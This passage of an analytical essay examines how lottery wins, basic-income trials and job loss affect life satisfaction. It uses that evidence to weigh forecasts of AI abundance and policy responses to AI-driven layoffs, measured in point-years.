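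The data don't yet cover enough time to tell. The layoff figures in Hartley and colleagues' study stop three years after ChatGPT's release. Economists usually date the China shock from 1992, so an equally early study of Chinese imports would have ended in 1995, six years before China joined the World Trade Organization and about fifteen years before the shock peaked.

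## Would AI abundance make people lastingly happier?

Extra money can leave people more satisfied with their lives for over ten years, so the optimistic forecast about AI could be right that the gain would last. It is more likely to exaggerate the size of the gain. Most of the evidence also comes from people who got richer while those around them did not, whereas Elon Musk is promising that everyone will get richer.

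None of the lottery studies below recorded how players expected to feel, so they can't show impact bias directly. They only show what an accurate forecaster would have predicted.

### Twenty-two winners in Illinois

The belief that lottery winners end up no happier than anyone else goes back to a small study that Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman published in 1978. They interviewed 22 people who had won between $50,000 and $1 million in the Illinois lottery, 22 people who hadn't won, and 29 people who had been paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their happiness at 4.00 on average, compared with 3.82 for the people who hadn't won. The winners also took less pleasure in everyday things such as hearing a joke or eating breakfast.

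The paralysed people rated their happiness at 2.96 on average, a full point below the winners, although in popular versions of the story the two groups were equally happy.

The study was also too small to support the claim about winners. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between the winners and the others, with its margin of error, was

$$0.18 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{22}+\frac{1}{22}} \approx 0.18 \pm 0.59.$$

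So winning could have raised happiness by almost 0.8 points, or about 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 10. That is nearly twice the average drop among Germans in the first year after they became unemployed. The researchers also had no ratings from before the win, so they couldn't check whether the two groups had started out equally happy.

Brickman's theory of adaptation became popular anyway. Replication Index (2026) suggests that the theory seemed to explain why many people with objectively good lives struggle to be happy, but points out that it can't explain why some couples live happily together for fifty years.

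### Swedish winners up to 22 years later

Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini had much better data for their 2020 study. In 2016 they surveyed Swedes who had played one of two lotteries between 1994 and 2011, so at least five years had passed since each draw. The Swedish Institute for Social Research's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life* puts the sample at 3,334 players. Just over 400 of them had won at least 1.5 million kronor, about $230,000 at 2011 exchange rates. The average prize was $106,000, according to The Conversation's *EuroMillions jackpot*. Chance decides who wins, so comparing winners of large prizes with other players comes close to an experiment.

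More than ten years after winning, the large winners were still more satisfied with their lives than the others. Most still had a good part of the money, and some had cut their working hours. They were happier with their finances, but no happier with their health or relationships. They also rated their overall happiness slightly higher, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

Lindqvist suspects that people asked about happiness think of how they feel at the moment, while people asked about satisfaction think of what they can demand of life. If so, a windfall, like unemployment, changes life satisfaction more than daily feelings. But the survey asked winners "All in all, how happy would you say you are?", which isn't a good measure of daily feelings, and didn't ask how they had felt at particular times of day.

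The gain lasted but was small. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 0.034 standard deviations of life satisfaction for every $100,000, or about 0.07 points on a 0 to 10 scale if the standard deviation is 2 points. Ana, the translator, expected an AI dividend to lift her from 7 to 9 permanently. At the Swedish rate, she would need about $3 million, and probably more, because each extra dollar tends to add less than the one before.

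So a player who expected $100,000 to transform their life would have greatly overestimated the effect but been right that it would last. Nobody surveyed the winners until years later, so we can't tell how they felt in the first months. Their satisfaction may have jumped by a whole point and then lost most of that gain.

Results from other countries vary. Oswald and Winkelmann found in *Lottery Wins and Satisfaction* that winning raised Germans' satisfaction with life, especially when the win was big. In a study of the Dutch Postcode Lottery, 223 winners of a median $22,500 were not reliably happier than other people. British winners, who typically got a few thousand pounds, had better mental health, but only about two years after the win. Adaptation should shrink an effect over time, so this delay is hard to explain unless winners needed those two years to change something in their lives.

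### A thousand dollars a month

A lottery winner usually gets the money all at once, while a universal high income would presumably arrive every month. Two recent experiments tested three years of monthly payments and got opposite results.

The research organisation OpenResearch ran a trial in Texas and Illinois from November 2020 to October 2023. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) describes its effects on health. Bohmann and colleagues ran the German trial.

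| | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| People who got the payments | 1,000 | 107 |
| Comparison group | 2,000 | 1,580 |
| Monthly payment | $1,000 | €1,200 |
| Increase in household income | About 40% | 46% to 110% |
| People in the household | Three on average | One |
| In work at the start | 58% | 94% |
| Life satisfaction in the first year | Higher | Higher |
| Life satisfaction in the third year | No different | Higher |

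In the American trial, recipients' stress fell by almost a tenth of a standard deviation in the first year relative to a comparison group that got only $50 a month. The difference was gone by the second year, and in the third the recipients reported slightly more stress than the comparison group, though this could have been chance. Life satisfaction showed the same pattern of early improvement that didn't last. Any improvement in mental health averaged at most 0.03 standard deviations over the three years, with more weight given to the later ones.

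This looks like adaptation, since the benefit faded while the money kept coming. But the recipients' circumstances changed too. They took on higher rents and larger monthly debt payments, and relatives may have asked for a share. Some may have dreaded the end of the payments, though that explains the third year better than the second, when at least a year of payments remained. The first year also fell in the worst part of the pandemic, when an extra $1,000 may have prevented more stress than it could later.

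The trial includes one of the few recorded forecasts of what a windfall would do. In April 2022, before the final survey, Miller and colleagues asked economists to predict the trial's results, and 41 of them made predictions about health. On average they were too optimistic. Their average prediction lay outside the trial's margin of error for four of the seven outcomes: general health, skipped medical care, doctor visits and exercise. It was not clearly wrong for severe mental distress, the only outcome about feelings. The economists seem to have misjudged what people would do with the money more than how they would feel.

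### Why did it work in Germany?

The German trial's recipients lived alone, were between 21 and 40, and had below-average incomes. During the three years, their life satisfaction was 0.35 standard deviations higher relative to the comparison group, and their sense of purpose 0.25 higher. An index of mental health and wellbeing rose by 0.379. It was still 0.331 higher six months after the last payment and 0.362 higher after 18 months, so on average

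$$\frac{(0.331+0.362)/2}{0.379} \approx 91\%$$

of the gain survived the end of the money.

People did adapt to the extra income. Their satisfaction with their income was 0.68 standard deviations higher after six months, but only 0.35 higher by the end of the programme. Some of that decline may have been due to inflation, since €1,200 bought less in 2024 than in 2021. Their satisfaction with their sleep and health held up. They had also saved over a third of the money, spent about 1.3 more hours a week with friends, and probably slept longer. People can get used to having more money and still benefit from spending more time with friends.

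Bohmann and colleagues argue that the Germans could change their lives because they had the money to themselves, while an American family of three had to share a smaller payment. Germans also have health insurance that covers nearly everyone. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, found that the American recipients worked one or two hours less a week, spent most of the extra time on leisure, and were 4.1 percentage points less likely to take part in the labour market. The German recipients didn't become less likely to work.

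These explanations are plausible, but the trials differed in so many ways that we can't tell which difference mattered. The German effect is also suspiciously large. The recipients got €43,200 in total, less than half the average Swedish prize, yet their life satisfaction rose about ten times as much as $100,000 raised the Swedes'. This may be partly because the Germans were younger and poorer than most lottery players, and the researchers measured the effect sooner. But disappointment could also have inflated the effect, because everyone in the trial knew whether they had been chosen. About half of the gain in purpose came from a decline in the comparison group, whose members had applied for a basic income and not got one. Bohmann and colleagues argue that disappointment doesn't explain their results. The trial also had only 107 recipients, so the true effect on the index could be anywhere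 from about 0.23 to 0.53 standard deviations.

Participants in both trials knew the payments would end after three years. A permanent AI dividend would remove that worry and might encourage bigger changes, such as having a child or moving to another city. But it would also give people longer to get used to the money, so its effect on happiness could be larger or smaller than in either trial.

### What people think money does

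People don't seem to exaggerate how happy the rich are. In *From wealth to well-being?*, Aknin, Norton and Dunn (2009) asked Americans in two surveys to rate their own happiness. Respondents also guessed how happy other people were at different incomes in the first survey, and how happy they themselves would be in the second. They guessed fairly accurately for high incomes but greatly underestimated happiness at low ones. The two surveys covered 744 people, according to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Aknin et al. (2009)*.

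This fits the earlier finding that people greatly overestimate how often poorer women are in a bad mood, while their guesses about richer women are closer. Someone can therefore be right about how happy rich people are and still overestimate the gain from becoming rich. Suppose people on $20,000 rate their lives at 6 and people on $200,000 rate theirs at 7.5. Someone who guesses 3 and 7.5 expects a gain of 4.5 points from moving up, three times the real difference. On this evidence, people would overestimate the benefits of abundance mainly because they overestimate how unhappy people are without it.

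The Psychologist reports that higher earners exaggerated the link between money and happiness more than others did, perhaps because they had more to lose. Many people who write about AI abundance are high earners, so they may also overestimate how much happier it would make people.

Happiness does rise with income, but each extra dollar adds less. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Income Inequality in America Is Hurting Collective Happiness* describes research by Matthew Killingsworth, who collected 1.7 million reports of how 33,000 American workers felt at that moment. Between $10,000 and $500,000 a year, average happiness rose in a straight line with the logarithm of income, so every doubling went with the same increase. An extra $10,000 therefore matters about seven times as much to someone on $25,000 as to someone on $200,000:

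$$\frac{\ln(35/25)}{\ln(210/200)} \approx \frac{0.336}{0.049} \approx 7.$$

Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that day-to-day happiness stops rising with income at about $75,000. When Kahneman later revisited the question with Killingsworth, they found that happiness keeps rising for everyone except a group of unhappier people, according to Semafor's *Money can buy you happiness*.

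Even an accurate estimate of how happy richer people are would poorly predict how money affects happiness, because good health and education help people earn more and may also make them happier. Miller and colleagues calculated how much the payments should have improved mental health if income caused the whole difference between their richer and poorer participants. The actual improvement was at most 44% of that. Someone who attributes the whole difference between rich and poor to money will be too optimistic about abundance, but their mistake is about cause and effect rather than emotions.

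### When everyone gets richer

Winning the lottery makes a person richer than before and also richer than their neighbours. If AI doubled everyone's income, nobody would overtake anybody. To separate the two effects, we can write a person's life satisfaction as

$$S = a + b\ln Y + c\ln(Y/\bar{Y}),$$

where $Y$ is their income and $\bar{Y}$ is the average income in their society. The number $b$ measures how much income itself matters, and $c$ measures how much it matters to have more than others. Doubling one person's income raises their satisfaction by $(b+c)\ln 2$, while doubling everyone's raises it by only $b\ln 2$. If $b$ were 0.3 and $c$ were 0.6, a lone winner would gain 0.62 points, but the same person would gain 0.21 if everyone's income doubled.

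Economists have argued about $b$ since 1974, when Richard Easterlin pointed out that Americans on average had not become happier as the country grew richer after the Second World War, even though richer Americans were happier than poorer ones. He concluded that people mostly compare themselves with each other, so $b$ is close to zero in the long run.

In 2008, Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged this with data from many more countries. They found that people in richer countries were more satisfied, and that satisfaction rose with income about as steeply between countries as within them. In the equation, comparisons within a country measure $b+c$, while comparisons between countries' averages measure only $b$. If the two are about equal, $c$ is close to zero, and general growth should help people as much as a private windfall.

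Easterlin replied that satisfaction rises and falls with booms and recessions, which can link it to growth over a few years, but that over ten years or more, countries that grow faster don't gain more happiness. The United States remains an awkward case for his critics because its output per person has more than doubled since the early 1970s, with no matching rise in happiness. Stevenson and Wolfers answer that much of this growth went to people at the top, so the typical household gained far less. The effect of income is also hard to isolate by comparing countries, because Norway, for example, differs from Sierra Leone in its hospitals and courts as well as its incomes.

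Kahneman changed his mind over the new data. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Kahneman on happiness and wealth* (2008) quotes him as concluding that citizens of different countries "do not adapt to their level of prosperity". But he explained this by suggesting that people everywhere judge their lives by a common standard of material prosperity, which changes as GDP increases. If that standard keeps rising, people in a country that gets ahead of the others become more satisfied, but an AI boom that makes every country richer might leave people about as satisfied as they were before.

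The dispute isn't settled, and it matters for the abundance forecast. Answers from Anthropic's employees implied growth of about 17% a year by 2030, which would double incomes roughly every four and a half years if it continued. Each doubling would make people noticeably more satisfied if Stevenson and Wolfers are right, but a decade of this growth might do almost nothing for average satisfaction if Easterlin is right.

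China in the 1990s may be the closest precedent for growth with mass layoffs. Easterlin and others reported in 2012 that life satisfaction there fell during that decade even though the economy grew very fast. They blamed rising unemployment and the loss of the social protection that state companies had provided.

The source of the money may matter as well as the amount. *The Amount and Source of Millionaires' Wealth (Moderately) Predicts Their Happiness*, by Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, reports that people who had earned their fortunes were moderately happier than equally rich people who had inherited them. An AI dividend would be more like an inheritance. The difference in happiness may be because earning money brings pride or status, or because cheerful people are better at building businesses.

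### If nobody has to work

Most people who could afford to stop working don't. In studies of American and Swedish lottery winners that Chan and colleagues review, 85% to 89% kept working. In 2026 dollars, the average prize was just under $400,000 in the Swedish study and $7.2 million in one of the American studies.

The Swedish figure is weak evidence, because a 4% return on $400,000 is only $16,000 a year. The American figure is stronger evidence, because winners who kept working had won $5.2 million on average, enough for about $200,000 a year at the same return. Winners whose jobs were rewarding or central to their identity were more likely to stay, while older winners were more likely to retire. Many Swedish winners used the money to take a few weeks of unpaid leave or work shorter hours.

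Like the research on unemployment, this suggests that people get something from work besides pay. But these winners lived among people with jobs, and more of them might have quit if their friends had been free on weekdays too. They could also choose whether to work, and people replaced by AI may not have that choice.

The Gulf states instead shared their oil wealth partly through jobs. In 2001, most of them employed over 60% of their working citizens in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90%. In Arab countries, public employees report being happier and more satisfied with life than private-sector employees. Chan and colleagues attribute this to secure jobs, higher pay and lighter workloads. Public jobs in the Gulf were so attractive that many young citizens preferred to stay unemployed until one came up.

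So people can be content with undemanding work that a rich state provides. But these studies compare public employees with private employees rather than with people who don't need to work, so we can't tell whether the job added anything beyond the salary. Gulf citizens also live alongside large numbers of much poorer foreign workers, which gives them a high rank in their own society that universal abundance couldn't give everyone. These guarantees were also vulnerable, and were widespread only until the oil price crashed in 2014.

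### Pain, illness and poverty

AI optimists also promise relief from suffering, and this part of their forecast may hold up better than the promise of extra wealth. Relief can keep benefiting people after they stop noticing it, but how much depends on whether they would have adapted to the problem anyway. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a woman with chronic pain rates her life at 5 and would still rate it at 5 in ten years. A cure lifts her to 7. She soon takes her health for granted and slips to 6.5, but she is still 1.5 points better off than she would have been. A man who has lost the use of his legs might fall to 4 at first but adapt until he rates his life at 6.5. If a cure then lifted him to 7, he would gain only half a point.

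Chronic pain and mental illness seem to be among the problems that people adapt to least, because they keep drawing people's attention. Coleman cites a study in which people with chronic pain were less satisfied with their lives than people with severe physical impairments. By contrast, patients on dialysis for kidney failure were in almost as good a mood as healthy people (0.7 and 0.8 on a scale from −2 to +2). The patients thought their mood would be 1.2 if they were healthy, an improvement about five times as large as the comparison suggests.

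Patients who received a kidney transplant also gained less than they had predicted, but few people would call their gain of 15 points out of 100 disappointing.

Hope can make an illness harder to live with. In another study that Coleman describes, people who had a reversible bowel operation were less satisfied with life than people who had a permanent one. Patients who hear that AI will cure their disease within a few years may be slower to make peace with it, and the promise will have done them some harm if the cure takes twenty years.

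Extra money appears to raise happiness more for poorer people. Dwyer and Dunn (2022), in *Wealth redistribution promotes happiness*, studied 200 people in seven countries who had each received $10,000 from anonymous donors. Pinker's *How Happy Can a Windfall Make You?* reports that recipients in the lower-income countries gained three times as much happiness as those in the richer ones. A commentary, *Inequality, well-being, and the problem of the unknown*, notes that the effects lasted at least six months. *Does Money Buy Happiness?* reports that a government programme in rural Zambia that paid women in poor households raised their happiness by 7.5 to 10 percentage points.

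Those results are encouraging but mostly short-term, and the American trial gives reason for caution. Its participants were poor by American standards, and in the first year the money made them much less likely to struggle to afford food. By the end of the programme that benefit had disappeared, along with the reduction in stress. The payments apparently didn't lift them out of poverty for good, so the trial doesn't show whether people who do escape it stop appreciating the difference. The timing of payments might matter too. *Right on Time* (2026), a review of more than 250 American pilots by the advocacy group Economic Security Project, concludes that cash helps most during upheavals such as a serious illness or the arrival of a child.

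People may even underestimate some of these gains, since they tend to overestimate how well others adapt to depression. If AI cured most mental illness, as Dario Amodei predicts, people's lives might stay better for longer than they expect.

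## What should policy put first if some effects fade and others last?

Policy should put lasting harms first, even when they look mild at the start. After AI layoffs, the largest losses would probably fall on people who never work again. The first two years after a layoff still deserve attention, because that is when the average loss of life satisfaction is greatest and the risk of death rises most.

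We can compare a short, severe loss with a long, mild one by counting point-years. A point-year is one point of life satisfaction on a 0-to-10 scale, for one person for one year. Losing 2 points for three years is a loss of 6 point-years, and so is losing half a point for twelve years.

### Adding up the years

Over six years, the average losses that Odermatt and Stutzer found among Germans who became unemployed add up to

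$$0.818 + 0.457 + 0.295 + 0.219 + 0.210 + 0.161 = 2.16 \text{ point-years}.$$

A forecaster who expected the first-year loss to persist would have predicted $6 \times 0.818 = 4.9$, more than twice as much. The same calculation ranks the other bad events differently.

| Event | First-year loss | Six-year total | Total if the first-year loss had lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death of a spouse | 1.24 | 1.9 | 7.4 |
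| Unemployment after a plant closure | 1.08 | 2.8 | 6.5 |
| Unemployment | 0.82 | 2.2 | 4.9 |
| Disability | 0.65 | 2.8 | 3.9 |

Of these events, widowhood reduces wellbeing the most in the first year and disability the least. Over six years, though, disability causes a greater total loss of wellbeing than widowhood. Assuming the effects were permanent would be a fairly small mistake for disability, but it would make the loss from widowhood look four times as large as it was.

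Small losses also add up if they continue. Six or more years after the event, people who had lost a job were still 0.17 points below their old level, and people who had become disabled were 0.37 points below theirs. The survey was too short to show whether these gaps lasted for decades. If they continued until the twentieth year, they would add 2.4 point-years to the twenty-year loss from unemployment and 5.1 to the loss from disability. More than half of the unemployment loss would then come after the sixth year.

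### If fewer people find work again

The German average of 2.2 includes a few people who stayed out of work throughout. Their satisfaction did not recover, so the forecast of 4.9 is more accurate for them. If AI left more people permanently jobless, the average would move towards 4.9.

Here is an illustration. Suppose that 10% of the Germans stayed jobless for all six years and lost 4.9 point-years each. The others must then have lost about 1.85 each to produce the average of 2.2. If we keep those two losses fixed and let a share $s$ stay jobless, the average loss is

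$$4.9s + 1.85(1-s).$$

| Share who stay jobless | Average loss in point-years | Part of the total loss that falls on them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 23% |
| 25% | 2.6 | 47% |
| 50% | 3.4 | 73% |
| 75% | 4.1 | 89% |

A forecaster who expects AI layoffs to reduce wellbeing as much as the German ones did would predict a loss of 2.2, and one who expects permanent misery would predict a loss of 4.9. The second forecast would be closer if more than about 55% of people stayed jobless.

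The 10% is invented, and the other numbers would not stay fixed. If half of all displaced workers never found another job, the rest would probably search for longer and lose more than 1.85. But joblessness might hurt less if it became normal. The 4.9 figure also obscures a difference between men and women. For West Germans who stayed unemployed, Clark and colleagues' estimates add up to a loss of about 5.5 point-years for men and about 2.2 for women, compared with having a job.

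### Jobs or money?

Income support alone would probably leave much of this loss in place. The German estimates already adjust for household income, so the 2.2 point-years mostly reflect losses other than income. In *Inequality, Unemployment and Contemporary Europe* (1997), the economist Amartya Sen accepts that governments can replace lost income but lists other harms, including family breakdown and the loss of skills, motivation and political voice.

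Suppose a training programme for 100 laid-off workers gets five of them into jobs who would otherwise have stayed out of work for six years. It saves about $5 \times (4.9 - 1.85) \approx 15$ point-years, or 0.15 for each participant. To produce the same gain with cash, a government would have to give each participant about €3,000 if money raised wellbeing as much as in the German basic-income trial, but about $36,000 if it raised it only as much as in the Swedish lottery study. These estimates are too far apart to show whether training or cash is better value in general.

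Income support also has benefits that these figures leave out. It reduces the harm from lost income itself, and it may save lives. Chan and colleagues describe research comparing American states, which found that more generous unemployment benefits reduced the effect of unemployment on suicide risk and self-rated health. In another study, plant closures increased depression almost four times as much among American workers as among European ones. Europe's stronger safety nets may explain the difference, but so may different attitudes to work.

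So the case for re-employment is strongest where jobs exist and people can learn to do them. If AI does most work better and more cheaply than people, a retraining programme may only change which applicants get the few jobs left. The five who find work would then take jobs that five others would have got, so the programme would save nothing.

### Early help or late help?

The first two years account for 59% of the average six-year loss, so a programme that starts in the third year comes too late for most of it. Even help that starts on the day of the layoff is late, because satisfaction starts to fall up to two years before the unemployment begins, which adds a third of a point-year to the total. Chan and colleagues also recommend acting quickly, because the psychological and physical harm begins at once and some of it may be permanent.

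The argument for waiting is that an expensive programme for everyone would spend most of its budget on people who would have found a job without it. Someone still jobless after two years can expect to lose another 3.3 point-years over the next four if they remain jobless, compared with 0.9 for the average person who lost a job at the same time.

Ideally, a job centre would identify in the first month who will stay unemployed for a long time. It can't do this by looking at how unhappy people are, because the Germans who stayed unemployed started out about as dissatisfied as the rest. Odermatt and Stutzer also cite a study that found no link between low life satisfaction and how easily people found new work. Job prospects in a person's occupation are probably a better guide. If a translator and a nurse lose their jobs in the same week and are equally upset, but only hospitals are hiring, the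 translator should get the retraining place first.

That suggests giving everyone inexpensive help immediately, such as a secure income and access to a doctor, and reserving costly retraining for people whose occupations are disappearing. They should not have to wait two years to prove they need retraining.

### Long-lasting harms that are easy to overlook

Coleman wants donors and governments to give mental illness and chronic pain higher priority because people tend to underrate slow harms. A half-point loss in wellbeing that lasts twenty years adds up to 10 point-years, more than four times the total for the average German job loss over six years. An official choosing between the two would probably think the job loss more urgent.

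Distress over minor troubles can outlast distress over serious ones. In one experiment, people expected their dislike of someone to last longer after a bad insult than after a mild one, but the opposite happened. People are also less likely to seek help for mild health problems, so these can drag on. Only 15% to 25% of Europeans who probably have migraines seek professional care for them.

People who give help may also misjudge what others need. Charity donors guessed that homeless people would rate the importance of physical needs, such as food, at 8.8 out of 10 and psychological needs, such as meaning and purpose, at 6.8. Homeless people rated both at about 8.5. A government that responds to AI layoffs with only money and food could be making the same mistake.

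Priority should depend on how much spending can help as well as on how long an effect lasts. If a treatment for depression restores 1 point for five years (5 point-years) and costs the same as a retraining place that saves 3 point-years, the treatment is the better choice, whether or not AI caused the depression. If nothing relieves a certain kind of pain, that is a reason to fund research rather than more clinics.

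### What to offer, and how to tell whether it works

Based on their review of people without jobs, Chan and colleagues recommend giving people a choice about whether and how they leave work, providing substitutes for what work offers besides pay, taking account of the norm that adults should have jobs, and maintaining strong safety nets. Coleman focuses more on how to choose between policies. He recommends asking the people affected how they feel about their lives in general before, during and after a programme, and asking people around them who did not take part.

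The evidence for substitutes is encouraging but uneven. Volunteering for as little as an hour a week is linked to better wellbeing among older adults, though people who already feel well may be more willing to volunteer. The evidence on public jobs is better. The Civilian Conservation Corps, which employed young American men during the Depression, lengthened participants' lives by about a year and raised their lifetime earnings by 4.6%, although it had no visible effect on wages or employment in the short run. A randomised experiment with Job Corps, a modern successor, had similar results. The original programme would have looked like a failure after a year, so benefits as well as harms can take time to appear.

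Chan and colleagues overstate their case when they call purely financial measures such as a universal basic income "highly insufficient". Their review excluded studies of basic income, partly because most recipients in such trials have jobs. The German trial is evidence against the claim, since recipients reported a greater sense of purpose as well as higher satisfaction. But it lasted only three years, and nearly all its participants had jobs when it began.

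Coleman's method could help settle this. A government could randomly assign displaced workers to receive cash, a public job or a choice between them, then survey them every few months for ten years. The group with a choice would be especially useful because people who choose to leave work may be happier for other reasons.

The two approaches differ most on dependence. Gulf citizens with comfortable state jobs reported high wellbeing, so a survey before 2014 would have supported copying the system. Chan and colleagues point out that when oil revenue fell, governments cut subsidies and often met the resulting protests with repression. They see a similar risk in marriages. Among Americans who divorce after 50, women's standard of living falls by 45% on average and men's by 21%, partly because many of the women had given up paid work to raise children. People can be satisfied for years with an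 arrangement that leaves them unable to cope when it ends. If AI companies or governments provide everyone's income, today's satisfaction ratings won't reflect that danger unless people already worry about it.

### What if people adapt to injustice?

Sen's best-known objection to making happiness the goal of policy is that deprived people often learn to expect little. In LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns quotes his remark that someone hungry and ill can still be happy after learning to "take pleasure in small mercies". Philosophers call such reduced wishes adaptive preferences. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, Sen would judge a life by what the person is really able to do and be, such as getting an education or staying healthy.

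If governments base spending on how satisfied people are, they may also penalise people for coping well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives Sen's example of a cheerful disabled person and an able-bodied person who is hard to please. A government that tried to make them equally satisfied would spend more on the able-bodied person.

Robeyns also gives reasons for caution, citing David Clark's conclusion that the evidence gives only limited support to the idea that poor people adapt in this way. The philosopher Serene Khader warns that outsiders can mistake a lack of options for a lack of ambition, or fail to recognise a good life in a culture they don't know. On Khader's definition, a preference is adaptive only if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, formed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and would probably not have formed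 in better conditions.

The objection has little force for today's long-term unemployed if we measure life satisfaction, because theirs stays low. It matters more if we measure daily feelings, which can be normal even in someone who badly wants a job. It would matter most if AI made joblessness common and people stopped minding. Suppose a 30-year-old without work rates her life at 7. If she has friends, a secure income and a garden she loves, nothing is wrong with her contentment by Khader's test. But if she gave up studying because she was sure nobody would ever employ her, she could have suffered a serious loss that her rating doesn't reflect. Surveys should therefore also ask people what they could do if they wanted to.

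### Is satisfaction all that matters?

*Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) gives medical examples of people who adapt to a loss and still care about it. Patients with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen for waste, had moods similar to other people's. Yet when asked to imagine that they had ten years to live, the typical patient would give up 18 months of that time to have normal bowels again. Many dialysis patients would give up more than half their remaining years for working kidneys.

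Perhaps these patients overestimate how much happier they would be if they were healthy, as the dialysis patients described earlier did. To test a related idea, Loewenstein and Ubel asked people without a disability to think about how their feelings about past events had faded. These people then gave higher ratings to quality of life with paraplegia or an amputated leg, but were still willing to sacrifice as much as others to avoid such conditions. Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that people care about things other than mood, such as meaning and the range of activities open to them. The legal scholar Matthew Adler similarly argues in *Happiness Surveys and Public Policy* (2013) that people have preferences about more than their own mental states.

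But choices can be poor guides too. Loewenstein and Ubel describe an experiment in which people chose between two operations for cancer. One had a 20% death rate, and the other had a 16% death rate and a 4% chance of complications, such as a colostomy. More than 90% of people preferred each complication to death, but most chose the operation more likely to kill them. Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, explore using measured experience to evaluate policy, partly because people underestimate how far they will adapt.

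For work, the two standards may conflict in the opposite way from the medical cases. Most workers in Jacobs's survey said they would leave their job if they kept the salary, but people who lose their jobs become less satisfied even at the same income. A government that relied only on people's choices might conclude that a guaranteed salary would make up for losing a job.

Loewenstein and Ubel suggest a compromise for decisions about public spending. Officials would bring together a random sample of citizens, explain what researchers know about how people feel in different circumstances, and ask the citizens to weigh that evidence against whatever else they value. After hearing the evidence on layoffs, the citizens might still decide that a career is worth protecting, and they would know roughly what the spending would achieve.

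### Suffering that passes, and deaths that don't

A person who eventually recovers has still lived through the bad years. Telling laid-off workers they will get over it, and doing nothing, ignores a loss of 2.2 point-years of wellbeing. Workers whose plants closed lost more than a point in the first year alone.

Deaths cannot fade at all. In the example based on Danish plant closures, 1,000 displaced workers suffered 2.4 extra deaths in the first year. Suppose each of those people would have lived another 30 years with a life satisfaction of 7. If we count a death as a fall from 7 to 0, each costs 210 point-years, and the average cost per displaced worker is

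$$\frac{2.4 \times 210}{1000} \approx 0.5.$$

That is nearly a quarter of the 2.2 point-years lost by the average unemployed German, even though very few workers die. If we instead assume that a life rated 2 is no better than being dead, the loss falls to 0.36 point-years. Deaths in later years would add to the loss. A doctor's appointment and a suicide-prevention helpline in the first weeks could therefore be worth paying for even if they didn't raise average satisfaction.

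### Which mistake costs more?

A government can spend money on people who would have recovered anyway if it wrongly assumes that a harm is permanent, or leave people without help for years if it wrongly assumes that they will adapt.

Swedloff (2014) cites an article by Cass Sunstein on the likelihood that American juries awarding damages overestimate how much an injury reduces happiness. The injured person at least keeps the money from an excessive award, but an unnecessary government retraining programme takes up people's time as well as money that could have gone to something else.

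Suppose a programme gets back into work a third of the displaced workers who would otherwise stay jobless. On the earlier figures, it would save about 10 point-years per 100 displaced workers if 10 of them would have stayed jobless, and about 61 if 60 would have. Spending the same money on treating depression would save 25 point-years.

| | Most would find work anyway | Most would stay jobless |
|---|---|---|
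| Fund the job programme | 10 | 61 |
| Treat depression instead | 25 | 25 |

If the government expects lasting joblessness and is wrong, it loses 15 point-years. If it expects people to recover and is wrong, it loses 36. It should therefore fund the job programme if it thinks the chance of mass long-term joblessness is above

$$\frac{15}{15+36} \approx 29\%.$$

So a government could reasonably prepare for lasting harm while thinking it unlikely, but that depends on what else the money could buy. If treating depression saved 50 point-years, wrongly expecting lasting joblessness would lose 40 point-years, while wrongly expecting recovery would lose only 11. The job programme would then be justified only if the chance of mass joblessness exceeded 78%.

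The example also leaves out how hard each mistake is to correct. A government can close a training centre it turns out not to need, but it can't bring back people who died after a layoff, and skills that have faded for ten years are hard to restore. Generous payments are in between, because people resist losing support they rely on, as the Gulf states found.

Governments can make both mistakes less harmful by tying help to actual outcomes instead of forecasts. For example, a law passed now could automatically extend income support and open public jobs once long-term unemployment in an occupation rose above a set level. The extra help would rarely start if most displaced workers found new jobs, but if many stayed unemployed, it would start without politicians first having to agree that the problem was permanent.
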